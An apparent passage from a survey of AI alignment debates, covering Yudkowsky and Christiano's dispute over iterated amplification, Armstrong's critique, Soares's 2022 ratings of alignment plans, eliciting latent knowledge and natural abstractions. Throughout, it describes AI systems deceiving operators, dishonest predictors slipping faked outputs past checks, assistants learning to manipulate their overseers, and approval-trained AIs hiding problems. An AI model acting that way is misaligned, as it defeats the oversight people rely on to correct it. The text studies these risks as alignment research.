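Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo stays aimed at winning because the rules of Go determine who won. He imagined a different program that plays slightly better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first program reaches after 100 steps, run it for another 200, and repeat. If training never uses the results of games, the program can only converge on the judgments it was already heading toward, which may be bad. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought this was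 good enough, because he expected that even people who each have only a short time would eventually reach good answers.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English and sits in a room, following written rules for handling Chinese characters that let the room give sensible answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky points out that if the room ordered dinner, the man's own taste in food would have no effect on the order. In the same way, a system made up entirely of kind people could do something terrible if none of them understood what the system was doing.

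Christiano once described amplification to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass one another phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the network's error changes as its settings change. The method avoids writing out a full table of this information, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million settings. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it.

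Yudkowsky imagines workers who each last one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He cannot see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, unless they blindly carried out the steps of some larger program. The understanding would then be in the program, and the workers could not tell whether its discovery was being used for good or evil. Letting them break the rules whenever their consciences objected would not help, because they would not know when to object.

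As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the first workers would be less intelligent than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. The bureaucracy might instead search for the answers its workers rated most highly, but he expected a powerful search to turn up answers that fooled them.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He thought a system becomes unaligned when something in it searches hard for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak assistants that contain no such search, combine them in a way that does not introduce one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful search together, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether people can divide hard thinking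 into small pieces, and he wanted to settle that by experiment.

Readers took up this question in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Christiano argued that many workers can share anything people can write down formally, including calculus. In his view, intuition only helps a person reach conclusions faster than the formal steps would. One commenter thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could replace one scientist with a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week. Each scientist has to absorb what earlier ones learned before adding anything, and ten minutes may be too short for that, even though the ten million shifts add up to about 190 years.

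Another commenter compared the bureaucracy to a company. Companies make things that no single employee could make, yet they don't usually go wildly wrong, because the executives have a rough idea of the whole. Yudkowsky's example proves that good workers don't guarantee a good system. To prove that amplification must fail, he would also need to show that every way of dividing hard problems hides the purpose of the work from everyone doing it.

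### The Rubik's Cube program

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and count its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals, and it would still pass all these tests.

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to test whether a program does X, but much harder to test whether the AI designed it only for X, because nobody can list everything else it might do. A careless team can train its AI on the easy test and go ahead, while a careful team has to solve a new problem first. Yudkowsky did not think the problem was unsolvable, but he expected an aligned AI to take two years longer to build than one built carelessly because of difficulties like this.

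Yudkowsky said he was still excited about Christiano's thinking because an exact imitation of a good person would put nothing into a program that the person would not, and so would avoid the problem. But real imitations are inexact, and he thought that whether they avoided it would depend on the kind of errors they made.

| How the imitation differs from the person | What happens to the protection |
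|---|---|
| Its outputs are very close to the person's on a numerical measure. | It disappears quickly, because a clever adversary can do harm with small changes. |
| It behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. | It mostly survives. |
| People cannot tell it from a human. | It disappears completely, because the imitation may do anything that people cannot detect. |

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but thought it implausible and had not planned to rely on it. He proposed two other safeguards. The first, which he called informed oversight, is to have a smarter AI examine the weaker one's thinking and recognise when an action has a harmful side effect. The second is to find the situations in which the weaker AI is most likely to do something terrible, or to show that it won't, either by proof or by understanding its internal workings. He expected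 both to be hard, and said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

Christiano plans to use amplification to produce the smarter overseer, so if a bureaucracy of short-lived workers can't understand difficult subjects, his answer to the Rubik's Cube problem also fails.

Some commenters thought inexact imitation might be safe enough anyway. One had discussed a thought experiment with Christiano in which humans try their hardest to be helpful, obedient assistants to a race of aliens. The commenter doubted that the humans could learn enough about alien life to avoid a catastrophe, but later came to think there are few ways of causing an existential catastrophe and most are easy to spot in advance. If so, an assistant that sincerely tries to help could misunderstand a great deal without destroying anything important. The commenter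 still thought it might be hard to train an AI to be such an assistant, rather than something that only resembles one.

### Imitation may need a dangerous imitator

Yudkowsky thought that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program could beat Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, in many different ways, but far fewer ways of playing would be so much like his that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

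An AI that imitated people perfectly would therefore need all their abilities as well as its own. Yudkowsky saw no way to avoid calling it a superintelligence. Developers would need this AI for the first round of imitation, so they could not have used iterated amplification to make it safe. He thought even an AI able to imitate people with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day could slip plenty of harmful things past its makers. They would have to keep it in extreme isolation and give it only fixed examples of human behaviour, because letting it ask its own questions would be too dangerous. And if they already had a safe way to aim such a powerful system at imitation, they could use that method to align an AI directly.

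Developers can avoid the superintelligence by accepting a worse imitation, but then they may lose the protection that made imitation attractive. Yudkowsky complained more generally that whenever he raised one difficulty, Christiano changed the plan in a way that seemed to make another worse. He wanted to see one version in which every part worked at the same time.

Christiano answered that his imitations would make many mistakes and might be incompetent, but he hoped to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He also denied that people would face a superintelligence at the first step. In an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, he had said that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 to help. The first assistant would be less capable than a person and similar to the AI systems people already had.

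Yudkowsky later objected that the first link in the chain would already have to be very intelligent, because a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI too weak to be dangerous can do useful work in the first rounds. Christiano asked skeptics to name the tasks such an AI would fail at, so that an experiment could show who was right.

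### Fourteen million days of human thought

Christiano once suggested a way to get honest imitation from untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million predictors, different enough that at least one would have no goal except to predict people faithfully. The developers would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, ask a real person, and discard the predictors that had been wrong. Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors instead of one takes a million times as much computation.

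He also estimated how often the developers would have to ask a real person. Suppose the bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor can corrupt the final result by faking about a billion of them. A billion is a millionth of a quadrillion, so the predictor gives a fake message a probability of one in a million each time and otherwise predicts perfectly. The calculation then goes as follows:

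1. To make room for the fakes, the predictor has to lower its probabilities for real messages by one part in a million. Whatever the real person says, an honest predictor gave it a probability of p and the dishonest one gave it 0.999999p.
2. Each check therefore multiplies the odds on the dishonest predictor by 0.999999. A million checks multiply them by 0.999999^1,000,000, which is about 0.37, or 1/e. The evidence against it is still only about 2.7 to 1.
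3. Seven million checks give e^7, or roughly 1,000 to 1.
4. Dishonest predictors can also gamble. If a million of them each risk their credibility on ten coin flips, about a thousand will call all ten correctly and improve their odds a thousandfold.
5. The developers need another seven million checks to cancel out this luck, which brings the total to fourteen million.

Each check takes a person a day, so fourteen million of them would take about 38,000 years of human thought. Yudkowsky suspected, but was not sure, that each bad predictor would need its own fourteen million checks.

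Yudkowsky could not see how a real computer would make the comparison, because each predictor would have to list a probability for every possible message. There are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages made up of letters and spaces. He admitted that he might be missing a mathematical trick. After five more minutes of thought, he added that a different training method might need fewer samples, although it would fail for imperfect imitations.

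Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the developers would need only a small fixed number of samples, perhaps about one, for each bad predictor. He did not give a method for achieving this, which he called a tricky mathematical problem but less frightening than the others they faced. Even at one sample each, getting rid of nearly a million bad predictors would take almost a million days of human thought, but he said needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker.

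Christiano did agree that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. But by then he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors, which he had listed only as one possible approach, so Yudkowsky's calculation was aimed at an idea that Christiano had largely dropped. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), where he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach was doomed, Christiano gave part of the credit for this change of mind to persuasive arguments from people at MIRI.

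### What would have interested Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wrote that he would start to be "pragmatically interested" in the method if he believed all of the following:

1. Developers can build AIs powerful enough to imitate people, and then to imitate teams of those imitations, before some unaligned AI ends the world.
2. The imitations reliably stay as good as the people they copy, in spite of errors in the copying.
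3. Enough of them together can perform a pivotal act, in a way that lets the goodness of the parts govern the whole, and this also survives the copying.
4. Developers can either trust one powerful AI to do the imitating or safely combine many that they don't trust.

Yudkowsky set limits on any scheme for combining untrusted AIs. It could be about twenty times slower than an ordinary AI, but not a million times slower. It must not use impossibly large tables, or depend on a trusted AI judge unless the proposer can explain where the judge comes from. It should need only about a hundred trustworthy people to supply the samples, and he thought even that many would be very hard to find. A proposer who wanted to use millions of people would have to explain how a mostly untrusted crowd could perform a pivotal act, and which government could be trusted to organise it.

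An outsider could check more of this than of the strawberry task, since anyone can measure a slowdown or count samples, but checking whether an imitation is still good after the copying would be much harder. "Interested" also understates how much Yudkowsky was asking for, because a method that met all four conditions would let an aligned system perform a pivotal act, which is nearly everything he asks of a finished proposal.

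Yudkowsky said that if Christiano had answered the technical objections, even with a scheme that needed a fairly utopian world government, he would have been surprised, conceded many points to Christiano, and wanted to help refine the scheme. He would not have tried to use it, because no such government is available. He expected any attempt at Christiano's actual proposal to stall before it started, to fail because its AIs were too weak, or to "just plain kill you" if they were strong enough.

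Yudkowsky would have accepted a twentyfold slowdown, but Christiano thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said this was probably the biggest difference between them. He wanted aligned AI to be as effective as any other AI, so that people who chose it would not lose to people who didn't. He thought that he and Yudkowsky otherwise broadly agreed. He accepted that getting a very powerful AI simply to give a person a strawberry captures the core of the problem.

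### What he granted

Yudkowsky thought the method could not work, but he conceded a good deal. He accepted that an exact imitation of a person is exactly as aligned as that person, which is not true of an AI trained to win the person's approval. He was willing to call Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and said he would be more or less content for someone to give them the keys to the universe because he expected them to hand the keys back. He also believed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. His objection was that Christiano's plan used workers who lasted a day, because developers could not collect enough examples of people working for a month.

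Yudkowsky thought the idea of imitating trustworthy humans might one day prove vital. He considered it "a large and unusual accomplishment" to have any idea that squarely attacks an alignment difficulty, even if the idea creates new ones. He recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", and wished Christiano knew how to use more.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that MIRI had not met the standard he applied to Christiano. "I can't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI," he wrote. He found it odd that other people expected to have a workable scheme already. He thought a sensible researcher would have ideas for a few of the problems and a map with the big unsolved areas clearly marked.

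In the grades taken from Soares's comparison, this puts iterated amplification "on target" but well short of "adequate". Yudkowsky said the method could not produce an aligned and powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence", which he distinguished from saying it needed a few more insights. But he added that nobody knows what further insights may bring. Christiano agreed that the method did not work in its present state and said nobody was claiming to have finished the job.

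Christiano was less generous about MIRI's research. He thought that agent foundations would face most of the core difficulties in his own approach, and that work on abstract questions such as logical uncertainty looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He expected the research to help a little, but could see it addressing these difficulties directly only if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he thought would be a very serious handicap. He could not tell why Yudkowsky seemed to find the problems about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, since in his experience he was making steady progress on them.

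### Armstrong's separate critique

Stuart Armstrong, whose utility indifference proposal had failed MIRI's requirements, criticised iterated amplification on different grounds from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected most to the imitation step, but Armstrong had no real objection to it and thought that experiments would show whether it worked. He was more worried about what passes from one round to the next.

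Yudkowsky argued that "preserving alignment" is not a clear idea, because nearly every AI is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it has no influence over who sends or receives messages. Each round of amplification gives the new assistant harder tasks and more options, so the old assistant's good behaviour is poor evidence that the new one will behave well.

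The assistants also need context. Suppose one of them is driving somebody to an important meeting, and there is a pigeon in the road. Whether it should brake may depend on whether the pigeon is common or the last of its kind. If every assistant needs to know everything that might matter, there is little point in dividing up the work.

Armstrong compared the person at the top, after many rounds, to a king who depends on his ministers for every fact. The ministers could push him into any decision by choosing how to summarise the facts, even if every summary was true, and they would not have to conspire. If the person asks several assistants for a plan and stops at the first one he likes, distillation trains the next assistant to produce acceptable plans as fast as possible. Armstrong expected the assistants to be extremely good at manipulation after about four such rounds. A well-meaning person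 could also cause manipulation by teaching his assistants to steer later users whose judgment he distrusted.

Yudkowsky could easily patch the particular failures he had thought of. But he considered it disastrous to keep patching a method until nobody can find another hole, and wanted a principled reason to think that further holes were unlikely. MIRI's security expert makes the same demand in the dialogue about passwords.

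Armstrong was less dismissive than Yudkowsky of where the method might lead. He thought somebody might well find a principled way to stop manipulative agents from forming inside the system. He could also imagine about ten rounds producing a team better than him at working out what humans want, which he would count as a kind of success for Christiano. He was least sure of his final argument, that anyone who had solved all these problems could build an aligned AI without the method.

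One commenter replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which may be easier for the assistants to learn than the user's values and more tolerant of errors. Armstrong was doubtful because he had repeatedly tried to make a strong form of corrigibility work and failed for reasons that seemed fundamental.

### What became of the proposal

Christiano's prize drew criticism of iterated amplification from more people. He had listed several obstacles that might make the approach fail, including that some parts of thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide. Wei Dai won the largest award, $5,000, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

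Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument close to Yudkowsky's. Christiano hoped to protect each worker from manipulation by showing it very little information. Langlois replied that a system of such workers could probably still run any program, so an attacker might hide a harmful program inside a question. Attackers take over computers in a similar way, using only scraps of code already on the machine. Hiding information from the workers might make things worse, since none of them would see enough to notice the attack. Christiano found the contest useful for clarifying his thinking, but it did not lead him to abandon the approach.

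In 2018 he also made a testable forecast. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without becoming cogs in a program they didn't understand. If so, he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations in one or two years. Two years later, somebody asked whether they had appeared, and he said he thought not. He reported reasonable progress on easier questions, such as physics problems, but called it "much slower than I had hoped". He said to look again in a year and to treat a lack of improvement as further evidence.

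This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because there are two possible explanations. Hard thinking may be difficult to divide into parts, as he had suggested, or the researchers may have had trouble running the experiments. Christiano said that the delay had mostly changed his views about people, institutions and getting things done. He later also worked on a different problem, how to get an AI to reveal what it knows.

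The dispute then turned to corrigibility. Christiano thought people might manage to train an AI to accept correction even with crude methods, and compared this to breeding an animal for docility. Yudkowsky used the example of a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime but reasons normally about everything else, an earlier version of his 222 + 222 = 555 comparison. He thought such a mind could exist, but that training would be very unlikely to produce one.

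Yudkowsky also became more doubtful that a safe system could be built up from small steps. If people could inspect each step of an AI's reasoning and know that the steps added up to an aligned intelligence, he argued, they would already have solved alignment and could build the AI directly. Nobody builds an airplane by working out how to build birds and then joining them into larger and larger platforms. By 2021 he had concluded that Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong.

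## Soares's 2022 comparison of alignment plans

Yudkowsky's review of iterated amplification examines one proposal in depth. In July 2022, Soares compared about fifteen approaches by asking whether each, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help people keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through a sharp left turn. He counted the answers himself and hedged most of the numbers.

| Grade | How many | Which approaches |
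|---|---|---|
| On target | About three | Work by researchers MIRI supports, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant |
| On target | One, perhaps two | Natural abstractions, and interpretability if its aims were ambitious enough |
| Useful aid | About two | Concept extrapolation, and interpretability with its current aims |
| Off target | Nine or more | Truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, AI services and others |

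Soares wrote that he was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many approaches bore on the central difficulty. He counted four or five out of about fifteen, roughly 30 per cent, so he does not reject every proposal by this standard. But a proposal can meet it with almost no chance of working. The count also gives a project with one researcher the same weight as a project with fifty. He thought most of the field's working hours still went to something else.

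His objections to the off-target approaches mostly come down to two. Some plans assume that an AI's alignment will keep up with its capabilities, and others hope that people can manage without any AI capable enough for a sharp left turn. Besides political agreement between developers and "superbabies" (children with engineered intelligence), he dealt quickly with these five:

| Approach, as Soares describes it | His objection |
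|---|---|
| Eric Drexler's AI services: split AI into narrow services, none of which has long-term goals of its own. | The services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain a general AI and the whole alignment problem. |
| Hubinger's suggestion in conversation: find a training method that makes AIs both capable and aligned, then publish it so that everybody uses it. | This assumes a solution and adds further steps on top of it. |
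| Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah's attitude: train the AI while watching for goals that differ from the intended one. | It does not engage with the sharp left turn. |
| Vivek Hebbar's argument: with a perfect measure of success, every training step would make the AI both more capable and better aligned. | Many of the gains in capability will not come from training. |
| An unnamed person's hope: deference and caution are broad targets that an AI could hit without understanding ethics. | Some targets are simpler than others, but nobody knows how to aim at any of them. |

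Shah accepted much of this in a comment. He agreed that his plans do not address a sharp left turn, because he thinks one is unlikely and is trying to solve alignment in the situations he does expect. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right. Both thought that a plan could fail Soares's criterion and still work, though neither thought he had misapplied it to them.

### Truthful AI

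Soares describes the proposal as training AIs to tell the truth and then asking them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone. If they are, they can also explain how to fix the problem before it grows. Soares attributes the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped write a paper on it.

Soares asks how developers would make an AI truthful and keep it that way, though he doesn't object to the goal. In his view, the proposal would make progress on the central difficulty only if truthfulness were more likely than other good qualities to survive a sharp left turn, and he had heard Cotton-Barratt discuss this only when Soares brought it up. Soares thinks nobody can reliably aim an AI even at making diamond, so he reads the proposal as a wish that somebody would solve a harder version of the same problem.

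Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper had other purposes. If society came to expect truthful AI, it might be better prepared for hard problems, including alignment. The subject might also attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment, and some of what they learned might apply to it. He called the use of a fully truthful AI to solve alignment "a hypothetical sideshow". The alignment appendix's main author agreed and said that making AI truthful would run into many of the same difficulties as making it aligned.

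Cotton-Barratt also said he did not work on the central difficulty directly because he could not see it clearly and feared that anything he did now would later seem to miss the point. He preferred to build up knowledge around the problem until it became easier to approach, as the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck did with hard theorems. But he thought the field would be healthier if more people tried to tackle the central difficulty directly.

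It is therefore fair to call truthful AI "off target", but that is a poor reason to count it as a failed attempt. The same may be true of Hubinger's entry. The appendix's author thought Hubinger had been discussing how to get developers to adopt a solution, and that anyone criticizing his ideas for finding one should have used his list of eleven proposals.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI may have information that its operators lack. Suppose it runs a warehouse, and thieves empty the shelves and replace the camera feed with an old recording. The operators see full shelves. The AI may have inferred from the weight sensors that the shelves are empty, but its training won't necessarily make it report this. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, mostly at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, aims to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the AI's own information.

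Soares describes a plan in which developers train an AI together with a reporter, which reveals when the AI starts to consider deception. A third system looks for situations that bring out the bad behaviour, so that training can remove it. The plan assumes that if training can create a mind, a similar process can create something that reads it.

He gives two technical reasons why a sharp left turn would break this:

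1. The AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Humans became technologically powerful through culture, with little change in their genes. If an AI gains ability in some comparable way, showing its bad behaviour to the training process may not correct it, or not quickly enough.
2. The AI's concepts may change faster than the reporter can follow. Soares imagines somebody scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. The scanner learns to decode vision and does well all the way up to primates. Then the animals invent language and topology, and the tools for reading vision are little use.

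A reporter that did keep up would have to understand a mind far more capable than ours, so it would probably have gone through a sharp left turn of its own. Developers would then need to keep the reporter honest, which is the problem that truthful AI left unsolved.

Christiano replied in the comments. He takes the problem one training step at a time, looking for a way to get from a reporter that works before a small change to the AI to one that works after it. If every step succeeds, the reporter never has to interpret a fully trained AI's unfamiliar thinking from scratch. His team also writes down specific ways an AI could become capable far beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after release, and checks whether a proposed method would still work. He had found real problems this way, but none he considered fatal.

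His main complaint was that Soares had given him nothing to check. He wanted to know what computation the AI might be running after a sharp left turn, why that computation would stay accurate in new situations, and why the reporter would not. He called the description "too vague to be helpful" without these details. It did not even help him understand why Soares found the problem hard, although he believed he knew MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI. He conceded that Soares could reasonably say the same about his own hopes for a solution.

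Another commenter identified a more specific disagreement about how the trained system learns. He took MIRI to be picturing a system that itself thinks, learns and plans for a very long time between gradient descent updates. A sharp left turn could then happen between two updates, which would break Christiano's step-by-step approach. But if nearly all learning goes through gradient descent, the approach has a chance to keep up. A third commenter questioned the comparison with culture, arguing that the tight limit on how much information genes can carry is peculiar to animal evolution and has no clear equivalent in training a language model. Soares's first reason is therefore much stronger for some designs than for others, and he does not specify which designs he means.

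Other researchers on the project thought he had also misdescribed its purpose. One said they explicitly do not rely on asking an AI whether it is deceptive, because it might not know. They want reliable answers to a narrower set of questions, enough to judge whether an action would have good consequences. This researcher thought the sharp left turn was mostly a separate problem. Someone else replied that it could matter too, if a reporter trained on questions humans can answer became unreliable on questions they can't.

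Wentworth sided with Soares on method, arguing that stating the problem precisely may be the hard part, in which case a researcher who works only on what he can already state will fail. Christiano replied that being concrete requires only examples, not formality. He would accept the sharp left turn as the name of a general pattern if people had studied several plans that failed because of it. But he thought existing plans failed for more basic reasons, so there was no such pattern to name. Christiano thus agreed that no existing plan was adequate but rejected the explanation on which Soares had based his survey.

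### Natural abstractions

Of the approaches that MIRI did not support, Wentworth's did best. It starts with a box of gas, which contains an enormous number of molecules. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time almost nothing an observer knew about individual molecules helps to predict the gas. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a human, unless it knows the starting positions perfectly, so both have reason to think in terms of energy.

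The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. It is the claim that many different minds learning from the same world will develop roughly the same concepts. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) describe how they have tried to make this precise. Their main tool is the "natural latent", a summary that at least approximately meets two conditions: it accounts for everything that separate parts of a system reveal about each other, and it can be worked out from any one of those parts.

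A biased coin shows how the conditions work. Suppose somebody flips it 20,000 times, and call the two halves of the record X₁ and X₂ and the bias B. Either half reveals the bias to within about one percentage point. If you already know the bias exactly, the first half tells you nothing more about the second:

P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B)

The bias is therefore a natural latent, but the exact order of heads and tails in the first half is not, because nobody could recover it from the second half.

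The alignment plan is to understand such concepts well enough to find them inside an AI, choose one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's search for plans towards it, a step Wentworth calls "retargeting the search".

Soares greeted this with "hooray". If an AI's concepts correspond to objective features of the world, people might be able to identify those concepts even after the AI has changed its whole way of thinking, and he considers identifying them the first step in aiming the AI. A colleague asked why he did not rate Drexler's proposal of a restricted language for AI systems as highly. Soares replied that Drexler was trying to get by with weaker systems, and that more general ones would end the world before the weaker ones could help.

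But Soares does not believe Wentworth's key hypothesis, at least in the form the plan needs. Objective facts might determine which concepts are useful, but he is more doubtful that people could practically find those concepts inside an alien mind. In a later review of Wentworth's research, he said he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. In 2022 he approved of what Wentworth was trying to do, despite a low opinion of how the attempt was going.

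Soares also underestimated how much Wentworth was working on natural abstractions. The Wentworth he imagined admits to working mostly on a description of human values, and Soares recorded that nobody was spending much time on natural abstractions. The real Wentworth replied that the work on values had only come up once in conversation with Yudkowsky, and that he was spending most of his time on how minds represent abstractions. Two months earlier, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) had presented natural abstractions as the centre of his research plan. The field is still small, though, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research.

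By the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought natural latents might be the only rigorous progress anyone had made on the core problem, and they were looking for the next advance. Their mathematics specifies which information a good summary must contain. It gives much less guidance on how a mind would write that information down, or how to derive the laws, such as the gas laws, that connect one summary to another. They understood even less about how a neural network comes to represent the structure of its environment, and without that understanding nobody can find the concepts to aim at.

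Readers of the update were sceptical. One thought that concepts like love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours, and that how people's values change as they grow wiser also depends on how their minds are built. Another said that Wentworth and Lorell had mistaken a slightly better understanding of some toy cases for being close to a general theory.

The second reader also doubted that anyone could retarget a mind's search. He asked what small change to a man's brain would make him devote his life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The man would keep asking himself why he was doing this, and an edit that stopped him from asking would probably ruin him as a mathematician. A third reader replied that people can easily imagine having a different goal and plan for it nearly as well as they plan for their own, which suggests that the machinery for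 planning is separate from the goal. The second reader accepted this for about ten minutes of work on a problem but not for a lifetime, and an aligned AI would need to keep its new goal permanently.

### One rater and imagined conversations

Soares showed only a few of his dialogues to the people in them, because waiting for their comments delayed publication. One reader said he would have been embarrassed to criticise paraphrases of researchers when he could have quoted them. Another accused Soares of misrepresenting Drexler, and thought Drexler's idea of dividing AI into modules was a good way to make systems easier to inspect and control.

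Only the section on Stuart Armstrong uses real quotations and emails. Armstrong was working with Rebecca Gorman on concept extrapolation, which tries to update an AI's goal whenever its model of the world changes. In their test, a program learns from labelled pictures of faces with words written on them. The happy faces all carry one word and the sad faces another, so the labels might refer to the expression or to the word. The program then sees unlabelled pictures in which the expression and the word conflict. It is supposed to detect that more than one rule fits the labels and keep each as a candidate for its goal.

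Soares took the proposal to be mainly about getting AI to ask people when the data is ambiguous. He thought this was worth doing, and even embarrassing not to try, but little help in aiming a very capable system at anything. Armstrong replied that asking people was a minor part that he had repeatedly tried to play down, and that the important part was the AI's ability to produce at least one version of its goal that humans would survive. The two men therefore disagreed about the proposal's main idea, even with Armstrong's own words available.

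The high marks for MIRI's researchers raise a different doubt, because Soares was the institute's executive director and it supported three of the four or five approaches he considered on target. MIRI offers money to nearly everyone whose work he rates this highly, so the rating may have come before the funding. But he warned that he would be especially brief about MIRI's researchers, and he gave them three paragraphs and a footnote, with no imaginary dialogue and no objections to any particular idea. Outsiders therefore have almost nothing to examine in his ratings of Kosoy and Garrabrant, whereas they can examine why he marked latent knowledge down. He did say that the MIRI researchers' work addressed too small a part of the problem, and moved too slowly, to improve humanity's chances by much.

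The survey also omits an agent designed by one commenter. The commenter had proved that the agent would not try to kill everyone if its builder set one parameter high enough, and that it would eventually become at least as intelligent as a human. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include a correct description of the world. The design is also too demanding to run as it stands, and might need an extremely long training period. The commenter regarded these as computer science problems that people could work on, and was baffled that Soares, Hubinger and Ngo had all left the design out of their surveys or teaching.

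A design like this comes closer than most to meeting the standard of security mindset, because it has an explicit argument that a stranger can check. MIRI's research on agents that are part of the world they reason about suggests one reply, that no real agent can hold a complete description of a world larger than itself. But Soares did not make that reply in his survey, so his silence can't count as a verdict either way.

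### Wentworth's ratings

Wentworth (2023), who has his own research programme, offers some check on Soares's assessments. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he reviewed several common approaches and was at least as blunt as Soares, calling them the "usual half-dozen standard bad ideas".

He had put the chance of the most popular plan working at roughly 10 per cent. Under that plan, developers reward an AI in the obvious ways and fix problems as they appear. He expects the AI to learn concepts close to human ones, which Soares doubts. He worries more about the rewards, because the people who give them make systematic mistakes, and an AI that learns to predict its rewards well learns those mistakes too.

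Wentworth is just as doubtful about repeated testing and repair in general. He argues that if developers failed to notice a problem in the first ten rounds, they will probably miss it in the next ten. Rewarding an AI for winning approval makes this worse, because it also rewards the AI for hiding problems. He expects ordinary engineering to solve whatever problems testing can reveal, so he thinks anyone who wants to improve humanity's chances should work on the problems it can't.

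Theorists tend to begin with a different idea, which is to find the part of the world that behaves like an agent, infer its goal from the evidence, and have the AI pursue that goal. Wentworth tested a very simple version on a real system before he marked the idea down. He searched equations describing how the bacterium *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals for an embedded statistical model that could represent the bacterium's beliefs. The results were extremely unstable because his definition left far too much unspecified. He concluded that the definition lacked some constraint that people rely on when they recognise an agent, perhaps that the agent's beliefs have to correspond to things in its surroundings.

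Soares and Wentworth agree that training an AI carefully and hoping for the best will probably fail. Soares expects alignment to fail when capabilities surge, while Wentworth also expects unnoticed problems to cause trouble without a surge. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because Wentworth quotes a passage from "AGI Ruin" to explain the danger of human feedback.

They disagree about natural abstractions, and Yudkowsky may side with Soares. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's concepts to be alien wherever it matters. Wentworth found that changing his own views on this one point made them much like Yudkowsky's. His guess suggests that two critics who sound equally severe can differ over a single claim about how minds form concepts, and that evidence for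 the claim could make one of them considerably more hopeful.

Wentworth's reviews also often return to his own research. He calls natural abstraction a bottleneck for interpretability, for the theory of agents and for the philosophy of what people really want, and at the end of 2025 he still thought it the obstacle most likely to stop any plan that was "not-otherwise-doomed". He may have found the central problem, or he may be seeing his speciality everywhere, as MIRI's opponents suspected of MIRI. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because of a habit he defended in his exchange with Christiano. He wrote that once researchers have a sense of where the bottlenecks are, they are right to ignore most strategies that don't obviously address them, and to "spot-check" one now and then.

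## Verdicts on having AI systems do the alignment research

Leading AI developers have come close to adopting a strategy of using AI systems to work out how to align later ones, so the critics have had to address it. The idea grew out of iterated amplification, except that the AI does its own research instead of imitating a team of people.

OpenAI committed to a version of this plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. They accepted that existing methods depend on human supervision and would fail for systems much smarter than people, so they proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. They would first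 have to align the researcher. AI assistants would help people judge its work, automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, but the strategy survived. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. People check that the first AI researcher is not secretly working against them. That AI then helps them align a slightly more capable one and estimate how safe the new one is. The process repeats up to superintelligence, with people doing less of the work each time.

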